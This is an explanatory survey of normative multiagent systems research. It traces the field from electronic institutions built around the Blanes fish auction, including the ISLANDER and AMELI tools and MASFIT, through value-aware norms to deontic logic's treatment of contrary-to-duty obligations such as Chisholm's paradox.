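# From electronic institutions to value-aware norms in normative multiagent systems research

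## Open agent systems, norms and values: the basic ideas

Research on normative multiagent systems, a branch of computer science, studies how rules can bring order to groups of programs and people who act independently. It borrows from sociology, law and the logic of obligation. The basic unit is the agent, a program or person that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. Jennings and Wooldridge, in an overview of agent technology, wrote that researchers had no real agreement on what an agent is, but thought most would accept defining it as a computer system that is situated in some environment and acts there autonomously to meet its design objectives. Their notion of autonomy requires only that the system can act without the direct intervention of humans or other agents, and that it controls its own actions and internal state. A program that decides by itself when to bid for its owner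 at an auction is autonomous in this sense.

A multiagent system is a set of agents that interact. If one team writes all the agents and their shared environment, it can design them to behave in an orderly way from the start. This is not possible in an open multiagent system, which any agent may join or leave and whose designer does not know how its members work internally. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, count electronic markets and dispute resolution among such systems, and note that their members have conflicting goals, behave unpredictably and may choose not to conform to the rules. Noriega (2006), in *Fencing the Open Fields*, concluded that designers may then need the kind of regulation that people already use among themselves.

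### A village fish auction

Noriega and his colleagues took as their example the fish market of Blanes, a port in Catalonia. *Regulating Virtual Interactions* (Noriega, 2007) describes how the local fleet unloads its catch each day in a large building where buyers gather. The fishermen sell through an auction house, which offers the fish, collects the money, keeps a commission and pays them the rest. The auctioneer starts each box at a fairly high price and calls out lower prices in quick succession until someone says "mine".

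By the 1990s the afternoon sales at Blanes were run electronically, as Noriega (1999) recorded in detail in *Agent Mediated Auctions*. A clock on a display board counted the price down, and each buyer carried an infrared device with a single button that stopped the clock. The winner could take the whole lot or only some of its boxes, and any boxes left went back on sale. Buyers bid against a line of credit with the auction house, so the fishermen were sure to be paid.

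Fishermen in the hall want high prices, buyers want low ones, and the house wants trade to continue in the future. A fisherman can avoid 14% value-added tax and a 2% commission by selling a box privately, outside the hall. But private deals reduce the supply in the hall and give buyers control over transactions, which hurts the fishermen as a group. Regulation therefore has to counter each fisherman's incentive to sell privately, even though all of them have reason to prevent such sales.

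Sociologists call this general problem the micro-macro link, the relation between what individuals do and how the whole social system behaves. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2007) ask the engineering version of the question, which is how to make the whole system efficient while respecting each agent's autonomy. They list three kinds of answer from Verhagen's earlier work. Under central control, the auction house would decide who gets which box at what price, which severely limits the agents' autonomy. Internalized control builds restraint into the agents, for example through "social laws" that a designer works out in advance. Structural coordination includes norms that agents learn by interacting with others. Which of these a designer can use depends on how much of the system is open, because a designer can't install a social law in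 a bidding program that a stranger wrote.

### Norms, and two ways to uphold them

A norm is a rule stating what members of a group are obliged, permitted or forbidden to do in given conditions. Boella and colleagues explicitly exclude the everyday sense of "norm" as an average or typical pattern. Blanes has norms of all three types: sellers are obliged to put fish of different quality into different lots, sales outside the hall are forbidden, and buyers are permitted to walk among the boxes and inspect them before the bidding.

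Computer scientists often write a norm with more parts than this. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) uses conditional norms, which combine a condition, the content of the norm, a deadline and a sanction. Under the rule on lots, a seller who brings in a catch (condition) must separate the qualities (content) before the bidding on the lot begins (deadline), or the house may take the lot back from the buyer and auction it again (sanction).

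The literature distinguishes two mechanisms for getting agents to follow norms. One is regimentation, which makes the forbidden action impossible. At Blanes, a buyer's bidding device stops working when her credit runs out. If she has a credit line of 500,000 pesetas and has already spent 450,000, she can buy only another 50,000 pesetas' worth of fish. The treatment of ties is also regimented. When two buyers press the button at the same instant, the system detects it and restarts the sale at a price 20% higher. Some buyers would rather avoid the increase, but they cannot, even if they are friends with the auctioneer.

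Enforcement leaves the forbidden action possible, but detects and sanctions it. The rule against mixed lots works this way. A seller can get a better price for a box by hiding poor fish under good fish, so the house has three successive defences. A member of staff inspects and tags every box, the auctioneer can split a suspicious lot just before the sale, and a cheated buyer can return the fish for a new auction. Each step takes more of the whole market's time than the one before, and does more damage to the cheat's finances and reputation. Noriega acknowledges that some sellers still get through, and that for some of them cheating may be worth the risk. For sales outside the hall, the house has no mechanism of its own and relies on the tax inspectors.

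The case for regimentation is strongest when strangers do business with each other. Noriega argues that people in electronic commerce need stable conventions and a guarantee that transactions happen exactly as they should, and a rule that nobody can break provides both. With such a rule, the house also never has to argue over whether a violation took place.

*Governing Governance* (2017) raises two objections to this. Regimentation works only if someone can build the barrier, and no device in the auction hall can stop a sale on the quay. It also prevents justified violations, such as a driver exceeding the speed limit in an emergency. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* adds that agents lose some of their autonomy.

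The second objection applied to the credit rule at Blanes. When the rule blocks a buyer's device, she cannot bid, even though she may be willing to pay more than anyone else, which is bad for her and for the fisherman. So the auction house added a discretionary rule on top of the regimented one. If the buyer asks during the round and has no bad credit history, the staff can extend her credit and auction the lot again by voice. The auctioneer may also refuse, and her prestige and experience count in the decision. This arrangement is sensible for a village market, but it brings back the personal judgement that the machine had removed. Noriega did not regard this as a defect. He thought that reducing discretion was a poor aim in itself, and that the mix of rules should be judged by whether it earned the trust of the people who used the market.

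### Institutions and normative multiagent systems

The conventions of the hall form an institution. Noriega takes the word from the economist Douglass North, for whom institutions are the constraints that people place on their own dealings. People often use "institution" to mean the organisation that guarantees the rules, and Noriega admits to using it loosely himself, but it is useful to distinguish the two. If all the staff of the Blanes auction house retired, the institution would remain. He compares an institution to a fenced plot in an open field, where agents can play on level ground whatever happens outside. Within an institution, words can have effects that they lack elsewhere. In the hall, saying "mine" counts as a commitment to buy, and theorists call the rule that makes it so a constitutive norm. An electronic institution is a software platform that mediates all interactions between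 agents and applies declared rules to them.

A normative multiagent system is a related idea with stricter conditions. Boella and colleagues published a definition in 2007 that had emerged at a workshop two years earlier. It describes a multiagent system joined to one or more normative systems, where agents can decide whether to follow the norms and the normative systems specify how, and how far, agents can modify the norms. The norms must also be explicit, which means they exist as rules and not just as a side effect of how the software runs.

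The first condition makes norms soft constraints, which agents can disobey. The designer therefore has to plan for disobedience by monitoring behaviour and then applying sanctions or rewards. A fish market whose bidding device blocked every breach would not meet this condition. The definition does not specify how an agent decides whether to obey. A buyer may obey out of conviction, from fear of a penalty, or because its programmer never considered disobedience.

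The second condition is that the system must have rules for changing its rules. Blanes, for example, has no reserve price, so a seller cannot refuse a bid for being too low. If the fishermen wanted one, further rules would have to specify who may propose the change, who must agree to it and which parts of the rulebook they cannot change. Boella and colleagues introduced this requirement because they thought an older definition by Jones and Carmo, though it allowed for violations, excluded the agents' control over the norms. They also objected that Jones and Carmo had counted the agents as part of the normative system. Keeping the rulebook separate from the people under it makes it possible to ask how each affects the other.

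Read strictly, the 2007 definition excludes the best-known electronic institutions. Noriega says that participants in the platforms his own institute built cannot infringe the conventions, and that changing those conventions requires a new specification. The field uses the term "normative multiagent system" more loosely. *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems* (2008), by the same trio of Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, arranges such systems on five levels. At the lowest level, the designer imposes the norms and the system enforces them automatically. It is safer to read the 2007 definition as its proponents' aim for the field than as a description of every system given that name.

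### Values

To judge whether the auction's rules are good, people appeal to values, which are general standards, such as fairness or safety, for judging states of the world, actions and rules. Noriega did this informally in 1999, when he judged that electronic bidding at Blanes had probably improved fairness and reliability but reduced flexibility somewhat. His software contained the bidding rules but no representation of fairness.

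A norm determines what is allowed in a particular case. A buyer and a seller who want opposite things can still agree on what the rule on lots allows for a mixed lot. A value ranks outcomes. For example, a day on which every buyer could see what was in the boxes may be fairer than one on which only experienced buyers could guess, but fairness alone does not determine whether a particular box may go on sale now. Values also conflict in ways that people cannot resolve by looking more closely at the facts. A value system therefore includes both a set of values and their relative importance to a person or group.

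Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model a value system as a weighted sum. Each value scores an outcome, and the weights express how much the agent cares about each value:

total score = w₁ × (score on value 1) + w₂ × (score on value 2) + …

Adding the missing reserve price would affect two values, fishermen's income and avoidance of waste, which are scored here with invented figures. Without a reserve price, all the fish sells, some of it cheaply, which scores 0.4 for income and 1.0 for avoiding waste. With one, prices stay up but some boxes go unsold, which scores 0.7 and 0.6. A fisherman who weights income at 0.7 and waste at 0.3 gets a total of 0.58 without the reserve price and 0.67 with it, so he favours the change. A buyer with the weights reversed gets 0.82 and 0.63,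 so he opposes it. They agree about what the present rule is and what each rule would bring about, and disagree only about the weights.

The same arithmetic can define the value alignment of a norm, which is the degree to which applying the norm leads to states that rank higher under a given value. On these figures, a reserve price is better aligned with fishermen's income and worse aligned with avoiding waste. The scores are hard to obtain because somebody has to decide what "fairness" means in a fish market before any program can measure it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that such representations are notoriously difficult to engineer.

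Judging rules by their outcomes is also a choice. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that it is by far the most common approach in work on values in agents, but other ethical theories start from duties or from character. In the voice auctions at Blanes, the auctioneer tosses a coin when two buyers call out at the same time. Most people would call that fair whoever wins, because of how the winner is chosen. A modeller can handle this case by including how an outcome came about in its description, but this makes the model more complicated.

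*Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) sorts agents into three groups by how much of this they can take into account. Norm-unaware agents don't know the rules, so something outside them has to make them comply. Norm-aware agents can choose whether to comply, and weigh their goals against the penalty and the chance of getting caught, much like the seller with the mixed lot. Value-aware agents can also help make and revise norms, because they reason about which values a norm supports. A value-aware bidding program could, in principle, argue for or against the reserve price.

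### From the 1990s to the 2020s

In the second half of the 1990s, Noriega and his colleagues built Fishmarket, a software version of the Blanes auction. De Vos (2025), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, traces it to Noriega's 1997 thesis. During the 2000s the work grew into general tools for electronic institutions, and by 2006 user tests were under way on MASFIT, a system that let software agents bid for remote buyers in real fish auctions. Researchers from logic and agent programming held their first workshop on normative multiagent systems in 2005 and a second in 2007. By 2008 Boella and colleagues saw interest moving from norms set by a legislator towards norms that arise among the agents. Over the same decade, a research programme named Agreement Technologies included norms, along with negotiation, organisations and trust, as means of reaching agreements between agents. Work on value-aware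 agents followed, and by 2026 Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues were trying to learn people's value systems from their behaviour, which earlier researchers had written in by hand.

This history produced several positions that researchers still disagree about. The builders of electronic institutions enforce order through the platform, which admits only legitimate moves. Deontic logicians, who study the logic of obligation, answer that a specification must also cover what happens after someone breaks a rule. A third group leaves the decision to the agent and studies how it should weigh a norm against its own desires. Researchers who study trust and reputation rely on the agents to watch one another. Advocates of value-aware systems hold that a norm needs a value to justify it, and that designers should state the value and test the norm against it. Sceptics doubt that this extra layer adds anything.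 Proponents of responsible autonomy want ethical considerations in the design of AI systems from the start. The widest disagreement is over whether alignment concerns the fit between a single AI system and human values or the rules and relations of a whole society of agents.

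## Electronic institutions: rules enforced by the platform

An early proposal for keeping order among software agents was to build the rules into the agents. In 1992 Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz argued that a designer should fix "social laws" before the system starts, much as a country settles which side of the road to drive on. In their model, a law is a set of restrictions that each forbid an action in certain states. Each agent also has states it may need to reach, such as a warehouse robot's delivery points. A law is useful if every agent can get from any of these states to any other without breaking a restriction, provided the other agents also obey the law. For warehouse robots, the law must be strict enough to prevent collisions but still leave every robot a lawful route.

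Such laws are hard to compute. A system with ten states and three actions has 30 state-action pairs, and a law may forbid or allow each one, so there are just over a billion (2³⁰) candidate laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is in general NP-complete. A designer can check a given law fairly quickly, but no known method finds a useful one quickly in every case. They also identified conditions that make the problem tractable, and in 1995 they applied the approach to mobile robots.

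The guarantee also holds only if everyone obeys, which a designer cannot ensure in an open system. A group at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) near Barcelona, to which Noriega belonged, therefore moved the rules out of the agents and into the environment where they interact. In *Engineering Multi-agent Systems as Electronic Institutions*, Sierra, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues complained that agent research had long assumed well-behaved agents in reliable surroundings. They argued that a system without some control may become chaotic once self-interested programs from different owners can join. In *Communicating Open Systems* (2012), d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues stated the position most plainly: the environment cannot control what happens inside an agent and can only filter the actions it attempts.

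### From the fish hall to a general model

Noriega's 1997 thesis turned the Blanes auction into the program Fishmarket, and he and three colleagues described a Java version, FM96.5, the same year. Most of the auction hall's rules carried over directly, but some needed changes because the bidders could be programs. Software reacts far faster than a person with a button, so the clock had to change. Ties also became more serious, because two programs with the same strategy may tie every time, while two human buyers who press at the same instant will probably not do so again. Noriega notes that repeated ties deadlock the sale unless the market has a way to break them.

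The auction suited this treatment because it is repetitive, its participants act in fixed roles, and a few words or gestures have an agreed effect. Noriega saw the same features in public procurement, racetrack betting and handling airline passengers' complaints. The IIIA group set out to build one set of tools for all of them. Designers would draw an institution in an editor called ISLANDER, and a program called AMELI would run it.

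The drawing starts from roles. A role is a standard pattern of behaviour, such as buyer, and everyone who adopts it has the same rights and duties. Internal roles, such as auctioneer, belong to the institution's staff, and no outside agent may play one. Arcos, Esteva and colleagues (2004), in *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions*, treat everything that agents do in these roles as an illocution, an utterance that performs an act, as making a promise does. They write it as

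ι(speaker, hearer, φ, t)

where ι is the kind of act (a request, a promise, a declaration), φ is its content and t is the time. Physical events enter the system in the same way. D'Inverno and colleagues compare this with correspondence chess, where a player moves by sending a message, and a letter or a homing pigeon will do as well as a hand on the board. The vocabulary, the kinds of act and the roles together make up the institution's dialogical framework, which fixes everything that anyone could ever say in it.

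A scene is a meeting that follows a script, so most possible messages are out of place at any given moment. The script is a graph whose nodes are the stages of the conversation and whose arcs are the messages that lead from one stage to the next. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) defines a scene by eleven components. The table illustrates them with a downward-price auction that follows the worked example of d'Inverno and colleagues.

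| Symbol | Component | In the auction |
|---|---|---|
| R | Roles | Auctioneer and buyer |
| CL | Communication language | Messages about boxes and prices |
| W | States | Start auction, bidding, call price, winner declaration, end auction |
| w₀ and Wf | Initial state and final states | Start auction; end auction |
| WAr | States where role r may enter | Start auction, for both roles |
| WEr | States where role r may leave | End auction, for both roles |
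| Θ | Arcs between states | Among others, from bidding to call price and back, and from bidding to winner declaration |
| λ | Label of each arc: a timeout, or a message pattern with constraints | Among others, the pause that leads from bidding to call price |
| min and Max | Fewest and most agents in each role | For example, exactly one auctioneer |

A larger graph, the performative structure, connects the scenes and shows which roles may move from one to another. At Blanes, buyers go from the entrance to an admission scene, then to the auction room, and from there to a settlement scene or the exit. Transitions serve as junctions between scenes. An "or" transition lets an agent choose where to go next, while an "and" transition makes agents wait for each other before going on to several scenes in parallel. The type of each arc leaving a transition determines whether the agent joins one, some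 or all of the running copies of a scene, or opens a new copy. The auctioneer's arc into the Blanes auction room has the type "new", so several auctions can run at once.

What an agent says in one scene can bind it in another. Esteva and colleagues express this with norm rules of the form

done(s₁, γ₁) ∧ … ∧ done(sₘ, γₘ) ∧ e₁ ∧ … ∧ eₖ ∧ ¬done(sₘ₊₁, γₘ₊₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬done(sₘ₊ₙ, γₘ₊ₙ) → obl₁ ∧ … ∧ oblₚ

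Here done(s, γ) means that someone has uttered a message of type γ in scene s, and each e is a condition on the details, such as the price. The terms with ¬ mean that nobody has yet uttered the messages that would fulfil the obligations. When all these conditions hold, the obligations on the right hold too. An obligation is a message that a particular agent must still utter in a particular scene.

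### One sale under AMELI

In an example with invented figures, a box of hake opens at 30 euros and the price drops by 0.25 euros at each quote. Arcos and colleagues report four quotes per second in these auctions, so the price falls by one euro a second. Two software buyers want the box. Buyer A has 20 euros of credit and buyer B has 100.

An agent starts by asking the institution manager to admit it. Each institution has one manager, which also opens new scenes. Once the agent is admitted, the AMELI platform connects it to a governor, a program that belongs to the institution and carries every message between that agent and the other participants. The agent only needs to be able to open a channel to its governor, so its owner can write it in any programming language and give it any strategy.

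To get to the auction room, A and B ask their governors to move them into the transition that leads there. Each transition has a transition manager, which checks that the agents may go to their chosen destinations and decides when they can proceed. Each running scene has a scene manager, which lets newcomers in when the scene reaches a state that is open to their role. Buyers can join this auction only at the start, so a buyer who arrives while the price is falling cannot enter.

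After eight seconds the price is 22 euros and A bids. Its governor confirms that the message is well formed and forwards it to the scene manager, which compares it with the arcs leading out of the current state. The message matches the pattern for a bid, but in this example the arc also requires that the price not exceed the buyer's credit, and A has only 20 euros. The scene stays in the same state, the other agents don't receive the bid, and A's governor tells A why it failed. Esteva and colleagues show a similar case from an actual run of a market where both buyers and sellers make offers. A buyer named BIGWire tried to order 0 units at 18 euros, and the scene manager rejected the message.

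The clock keeps running after A's failed bid, and one second later B bids at 21 euros. The bid meets every condition, so the scene manager passes it on and moves the scene to its next state. The auctioneer declares B the winner, and B's credit drops to 79 euros.

The declaration also puts B in debt. Each governor keeps its agent's norms as pairs of rules in an inference engine. When B wins at 21 euros, the first rule of a pair records that B must pay 21 euros in the settlement scene and adds the second rule, with B's name and the amount filled in. When B pays, the second rule deletes the debt and then itself. B can ask its governor at any time what it still owes.

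The debt also shows a limit of regimentation. The platform can block a forbidden message, such as the rejected bid, but it cannot make an agent send a required one. A designer can make settlement the only way out, as in Noriega's example of letting buyers leave only when they have paid all dues, but if B's owner switches it off, the debt is still unpaid. Real markets deal with this outside the software. Noriega explains that in MASFIT, the system for remote bidding in fish auctions, the auction house pays the seller in any case and then draws on a credit line or escrow that the buyer had to set up by contract.

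### Tools and institutions in use

Fishmarket could run only fish auctions. The later tools separated the rules from the program that applies them. ISLANDER (2002) saves a drawing of the rules as a file, which AMELI reads without further programming. To change the rules, a designer loads a new file. By 2004 the group had combined these two with other tools in a suite called EIDE. SIMDEI simulates an institution with different populations of agents before it opens. aBUILDER generates the skeleton of an agent for a given role, and the owner adds its decision-making. A monitoring tool displays every event in a run, including actions the platform rejected. Later additions let people take part through web pages and three-dimensional virtual worlds. The group also proposed a peer-to-peer architecture to cope with larger numbers of agents. *Modeling Agent Institutions*, by Fornara, Lopes Cardoso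 and colleagues, describes a prototype of this architecture as under construction.

ISLANDER also checks that every term used in the rules has a definition, that no agent can get stuck between scenes, that each scene's script can run from start to finish, and that agents who incur an obligation can reach the scene where they must fulfil it. D'Inverno and colleagues demonstrate by hand one such requirement, that for each state where a role may enter a scene, there must be a later state where the same role may leave. A specification that gives the auctioneer no exit fails this test. They acknowledge that ISLANDER's checks are incomplete and hard to extend, and that no automatic method proves that a system built with the tools satisfies the whole formal model.

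MASFIT was the main attempt to use these tools in a working market. Its backers were the Catalan regional government, the auction houses of three ports, and AUTEC, a firm that supplied the halls with clocks and bidding devices. Bidding in the halls had to continue unchanged, and remote buyers had to follow the same conventions and be able to bid in all the ports at once. The institution therefore has two levels. The auction houses share the scenes for admission to the federation and for market information, while each house has its own scenes for registering fish, bidding and announcing results. Each house wanted to keep control over who bids in its hall, so it can refuse a buyer whom the federation has admitted.

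Remote buyers take part through software agents. A buyer gives an agent a shopping list, sets the parameters of a ready-made strategy and enters the cost of transport from each port. The agent can then compare prices along the coast faster than any person could. Buyers can also train their agents on data from past auctions.

Little is recorded about MASFIT's actual use. Noriega reported in 2006 that it was in user tests, with commercial launch depending on AUTEC's business model, and in 2007 he called it a production system. Neither paper gives the number of buyers, the number of boxes sold or the prices achieved. Arcos and colleagues expected more buyers to raise prices for the fishermen, but they reported no sales data to test this. MASFIT is therefore good evidence that the tools could handle the rules of a real auction, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone was better off.

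Noriega's largest example is Compranet, the Mexican federal government's online procurement system, which has no software agents and does not run on AMELI. It began as a prototype in 1995 and became fully functional around 2002. The law required all federal ministries and agencies, and state companies such as the oil producer Pemex, to use it for their purchases and building contracts. Once it was working, officials rewrote the procurement regulations to describe how the system functioned.

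Compranet is also much less strict than MASFIT. It enforces deadlines and keeps copies of every document, but its rules leave room for interpretation. It relies on publicity, the opposed interests of buyers and suppliers, heavy penalties, and a central authority that settles disagreements. Noriega counts both systems as electronic institutions. If he is right, filtering every action is only one way to run an electronic institution, and Compranet, the example with the widest reach, did not depend on it.

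### What the platform cannot see

AMELI can filter only the messages that pass through it, which recreates the earlier problem of fish sold on the quay. MASFIT lets one buyer send teams of agents that share a plan, and nothing in AMELI could stop agents of rival buyers from agreeing elsewhere to keep prices down, since each of their bids would be valid. Arcos and colleagues concede part of this at the outset, claiming only a restricted kind of openness among parties willing to conform to common explicit conventions. Noriega replies that an institution always needs outside support. Contracts have to establish that a message in the virtual hall transfers real fish and real money, and he lists the duty of sellers to bring their catch to the house among the rules that such contracts usually cover. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means that the platform alone does not produce the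 order its builders promise.

Whoever runs the platform also gains considerable power. AUTEC supplied the technology that enforced MASFIT's rules and also offered buyers ready-made bidding agents. Noriega points out that this blurs the line between an independent market-maker and a buyer. Participants can see what the monitoring tool displays, but they depend on the operator for the software that determines which of their messages count.

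Another weakness is that an ISLANDER file does not state the purpose of its rules. It contains the steps of the auction and the credit limit, but not that the limit protects fishermen from unpaid bills or that the common clock is there for fairness. If a remote buyer's messages arrive half a second late, at four quotes per second the price will have moved two steps, and the buyer may lose boxes that a person in the hall would have won. Every message would still follow the script, and ISLANDER's structural checks would not detect a problem. It is just as possible for a fast program to beat everyone in the hall unfairly.

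Noriega describes keeping the fairness, transparency and efficiency of the traditional auctions as a challenging design problem, and Arcos and colleagues say that MASFIT guarantees remote buyers the same information and bidding opportunities. The designers discussed these aims in their papers but did not include them in the specification. Fornara and colleagues accept that the model "does not capture system goals explicitly", but reply that designers can define variables that measure performance against their goals, and that staff agents can act on these variables. This helps if someone has already decided what to measure, but it does not connect a particular rule with its reason. A designer who wants to drop the credit limit therefore cannot find out from the specification what would be lost. For this reason, later versions of the approach made stated values part of the design.

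### Rules that nobody can break

D'Inverno and colleagues report three arguments from other researchers for letting agents break norms. First, people can break norms in human legal systems, and normative multiagent systems may one day have to do the job of complex legal systems. Second, a norm can conflict with the group's goals, so that an agent contributes more by breaking it. Third, autonomy means little if an agent cannot choose to disobey.

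Noriega accepts that his own systems are strict. He writes that in MASFIT, a buyer's agent has no choice over how it buys fish and can decide only the content of the bids that the rules allow. He adds that this is quite enough for an auction market, since the buyer still decides what to buy, when to bid and how much to pay. Fornara and colleagues also reject the idea that norms are relevant only where agents can violate them. They think markets may need full regimentation, while conflict resolution may not.

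The case for strict enforcement by the platform is convincing for markets, at least for bidding, but weaker elsewhere, as Noriega acknowledges. Doctors need room to depart from a protocol when a case is atypical, and he wonders whether an electronic institution for a hospital would be feasible, safe or even legal. In public procurement some discretion is unavoidable, and a designer would have to choose between recording a breach, penalising it and calling in a human authority. He says such settings need rules with sanctions and repairs attached, which the strict version could not express.

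The builders' main reply is that the strictness comes from one version of the software, not from the idea of an electronic institution. D'Inverno and colleagues write that their model does not depend on any particular way of enforcing norms. Fornara and colleagues explain how a designer can loosen enforcement. The simplest way is to leave some rules out of the scene graphs and have staff agents enforce them. These agents may let a breach pass, although the institution still registers it. Alternatively, an inference engine can examine each message before it reaches the scene. The engine rejects messages that break a regimented rule. It lets through those that break a softer rule, then applies the corrective action the designer has attached. With this second method, the hall at Blanes could accept a bid above the buyer's credit and require a deposit by the evening.

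Fornara and colleagues, who include Noriega, also compare the IIIA group's tools with OCeAN, a framework that Fornara helped to create. OCeAN distinguishes between power and permission. An agent without the power to perform an action achieves nothing by attempting it, like a spectator who shouts "mine" at an auction. An agent that has the power but not the permission does change the situation, but commits a violation. For example, a registered buyer who bids against the rules would get the fish and also face a penalty. In the strict version of AMELI, both agents' messages would fail.

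Whether the builders of electronic institutions were working with norms depends partly on what counts as a norm. D'Inverno and colleagues use no logic of obligation in their model, but suggest that it contains norms implicitly, since an open path through a scene amounts to a permission and a state with only one way forward amounts to an obligation. Noriega, addressing lawyers, lists blame, punishment, reward and restoration among the things that future institutions would have to handle, and asks whether he should refrain from calling them normative. The paths in a scene graph are enough as long as every agent stays on them. A system that lets agents leave the path has to specify what they must do afterwards. Deontic logicians had already spent decades studying duties of this kind, which arise only when another duty has been violated.

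## Deontic logic: norms as obligations that can be broken

A buyer who wins a box of hake for 21 euros and never pays has broken a rule that the platform could not regiment. The auction house can plan for this, for example with a surcharge on late payment, but its software must then represent a duty that the buyer has failed to perform. Meyer and Wieringa (1993), in the preface to *Deontic Logic in Computer Science*, complained that most specifications of computer systems left out illegal behaviour altogether, and so could not state what should follow when "illegal but possible" behaviour occurred. They proposed using deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, and saw uses for it in security policies, fault-tolerant systems and legal expert systems.

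Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, make the case with databases. A hard constraint describes something that cannot happen in the world, such as a person's age going down, so any record that breaks it must be an error. A soft constraint describes something that should not happen but may, such as a reader keeping a library book for longer than three weeks. If a designer makes the three-week limit a hard constraint, the database will reject a true record of an overdue book, and the librarian can't see which readers to chase. Meyer and colleagues instead write the rule in two parts:

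[borrow(p, b)] O(return(p, b)) ≤ 3 weeks

V_return(p, b) → O(pay(p, $2, b))

The first line means that after person p borrows book b, p ought to return it within three weeks. If p fails to, V marks the violation, and the second line creates a new duty to pay a two-dollar fine.

### Standard deontic logic

In the historical survey that opens the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Gabbay, Horty and colleagues, 2013), Hilpinen and McNamara trace the basic idea of deontic logic to medieval philosophy. Many fourteenth-century philosophers treated obligation as a kind of necessity and permission as a kind of possibility. In *Introduction*, McNamara and Prakken credit the modern discipline to a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright. Logicians later turned his system into what they now call standard deontic logic (SDL).

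SDL adds an operator O to ordinary propositional logic, and Oφ means "it ought to be that φ". Permission and prohibition need no axioms of their own, since φ is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory (Pφ = ¬O¬φ) and forbidden if its opposite is obligatory (Fφ = O¬φ). Three principles govern O:

- K: O(φ → ψ) → (Oφ → Oψ)
- D: ¬O⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction
- N: if φ is a theorem, so is Oφ

Given the other two, D implies that obligations cannot conflict: ¬(Oφ ∧ O¬φ). The usual interpretation uses possible worlds. Each world has ideal alternatives, in which everything is as it should be, and Oφ is true in a world if φ holds in all of its ideal alternatives. D amounts to assuming that every world has at least one.

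Some theorems of SDL sound wrong. If the buyer ought to pay, it follows in SDL that he ought to either pay or burn the fish. If he ought to help an injured man, it also follows that the man ought to be injured, since helping an injured man requires that he be injured. Hilpinen and McNamara found the second problem in the work of Stephen Langton, who died in 1228. Langton observed that a man may will to visit his sick father without willing his father to be sick.

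Meyer and colleagues list a dozen such paradoxes and claim that nearly all of them are harmless to someone specifying a computer system. The first example is harmless because a buyer who burns the fish satisfies "pay or burn" but still violates the duty to pay, and the software will register that violation. They make an exception for contrary-to-duty obligations, which take effect when someone has violated another obligation. These are also the ones an auction house needs most. Prakken, in *Agents and Norms*, gives the everyday example of a duty to keep promises, joined to a duty to pay for the damage if one breaks them.

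### The late payer

In 1963, Roderick Chisholm published the best-known problem with these obligations. In a version for the auction, p stands for "the buyer pays on time" and s for "the buyer pays a surcharge".

1. The buyer ought to pay on time: Op
2. It ought to be that if he pays on time, he pays no surcharge: O(p → ¬s)
3. If he does not pay on time, he ought to pay the surcharge: ¬p → Os
4. He does not pay on time: ¬p

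Any clerk in the hall would accept all four. They are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. In SDL, however, they lead to a contradiction in four steps:

- By K, statement 2 gives Op → O¬s.
- Together with statement 1, this gives O¬s, so he ought not to pay the surcharge.
- Statements 3 and 4 give Os, so he ought to pay it.
- By D, Os and O¬s cannot both hold.

In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. A program that reasoned this way could conclude that the buyer owes a million euros, or that he owes nothing.

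Meyer and colleagues show that the problem remains even if statements 2 and 3 are written in the same form. At present, "ought" covers the whole of statement 2 but only the second half of statement 3. If statement 3 becomes O(¬p → s), it follows from statement 1 alone, so the surcharge rule adds nothing. Statement 1 also implies O(¬p → ¬s), and the clerk cannot use either formula to conclude from a late payment that this buyer owes the surcharge. If statement 2 instead becomes p → O¬s, it follows from the mere fact that the buyer did not pay on time, whatever the house rules are.

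Giving up D also removes the formal contradiction, but Meyer and colleagues are reluctant to do this because D is the axiom logicians have historically associated with obligation. It also wouldn't help the clerk, because with K and N still in place, Os and O¬s together make every statement obligatory.

The trouble comes from how SDL interprets "ought". The buyer pays on time in every ideal alternative, so these alternatives provide no information about what a late payer should do.

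Meyer and colleagues respond by separating two kinds of "ought". Ought-to-be concerns which states of a system are ideal, and they handle it with several obligation operators instead of one. Ought-to-do concerns actions, which they handle with dynamic logic, a logic of what holds after an action. The library rule is an ought-to-do. In the auction, the duty to pay on time would apply before the deadline and the duty to pay the surcharge after it.

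This suits payments, but some contrary-to-duty rules involve no order in time. Prakken and Marek Sergot gave the example of a holiday cottage that must have neither a fence nor a dog, but if it has a dog, must have both a fence and a warning sign. The dog, the fence and the sign are all present at once, so a solution that depends on a deadline doesn't apply.

### Norms as pairs

In *Input/Output Logics*, Makinson and van der Torre (2000) changed how logicians write norms down, and they explain why in *What is Input/Output Logic?* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2007). People can obey or ignore a norm such as "pay by the evening", but it can't be true or false. SDL nevertheless joins norms with "not" and "and" as if they were statements of fact. Philosophers had noticed this problem in the 1930s but did little about it for decades.

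In input/output logic, a norm is a pair (a, x), where a is a condition and x is what ought to be the case when a holds. A rulebook is a set G of such pairs. The simplest way to apply it to a set of facts A is

out₁(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))

where Cn means "everything that follows logically from". The calculation first works out what follows from the facts. It then collects the result x of every norm whose condition is among those consequences, and finally adds whatever follows from these results. The facts themselves do not automatically become part of the output, so a buyer's failure to pay does not turn into a duty not to pay.

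The auction house's rulebook has three pairs, where t is a condition that always holds:

G = {(t, p), (p, ¬s), (¬p, s)}

When the buyer pays late, the input is ¬p. The first and third norms apply, and the output is p and s, so he ought to pay on time and ought to pay the surcharge. These obligations do not contradict each other, but he can no longer meet the first. A stronger operation, called reusable output, feeds results back in as conditions. The p from the first norm then triggers the second norm, which yields ¬s and recreates Chisholm's conflict with the s from the third.

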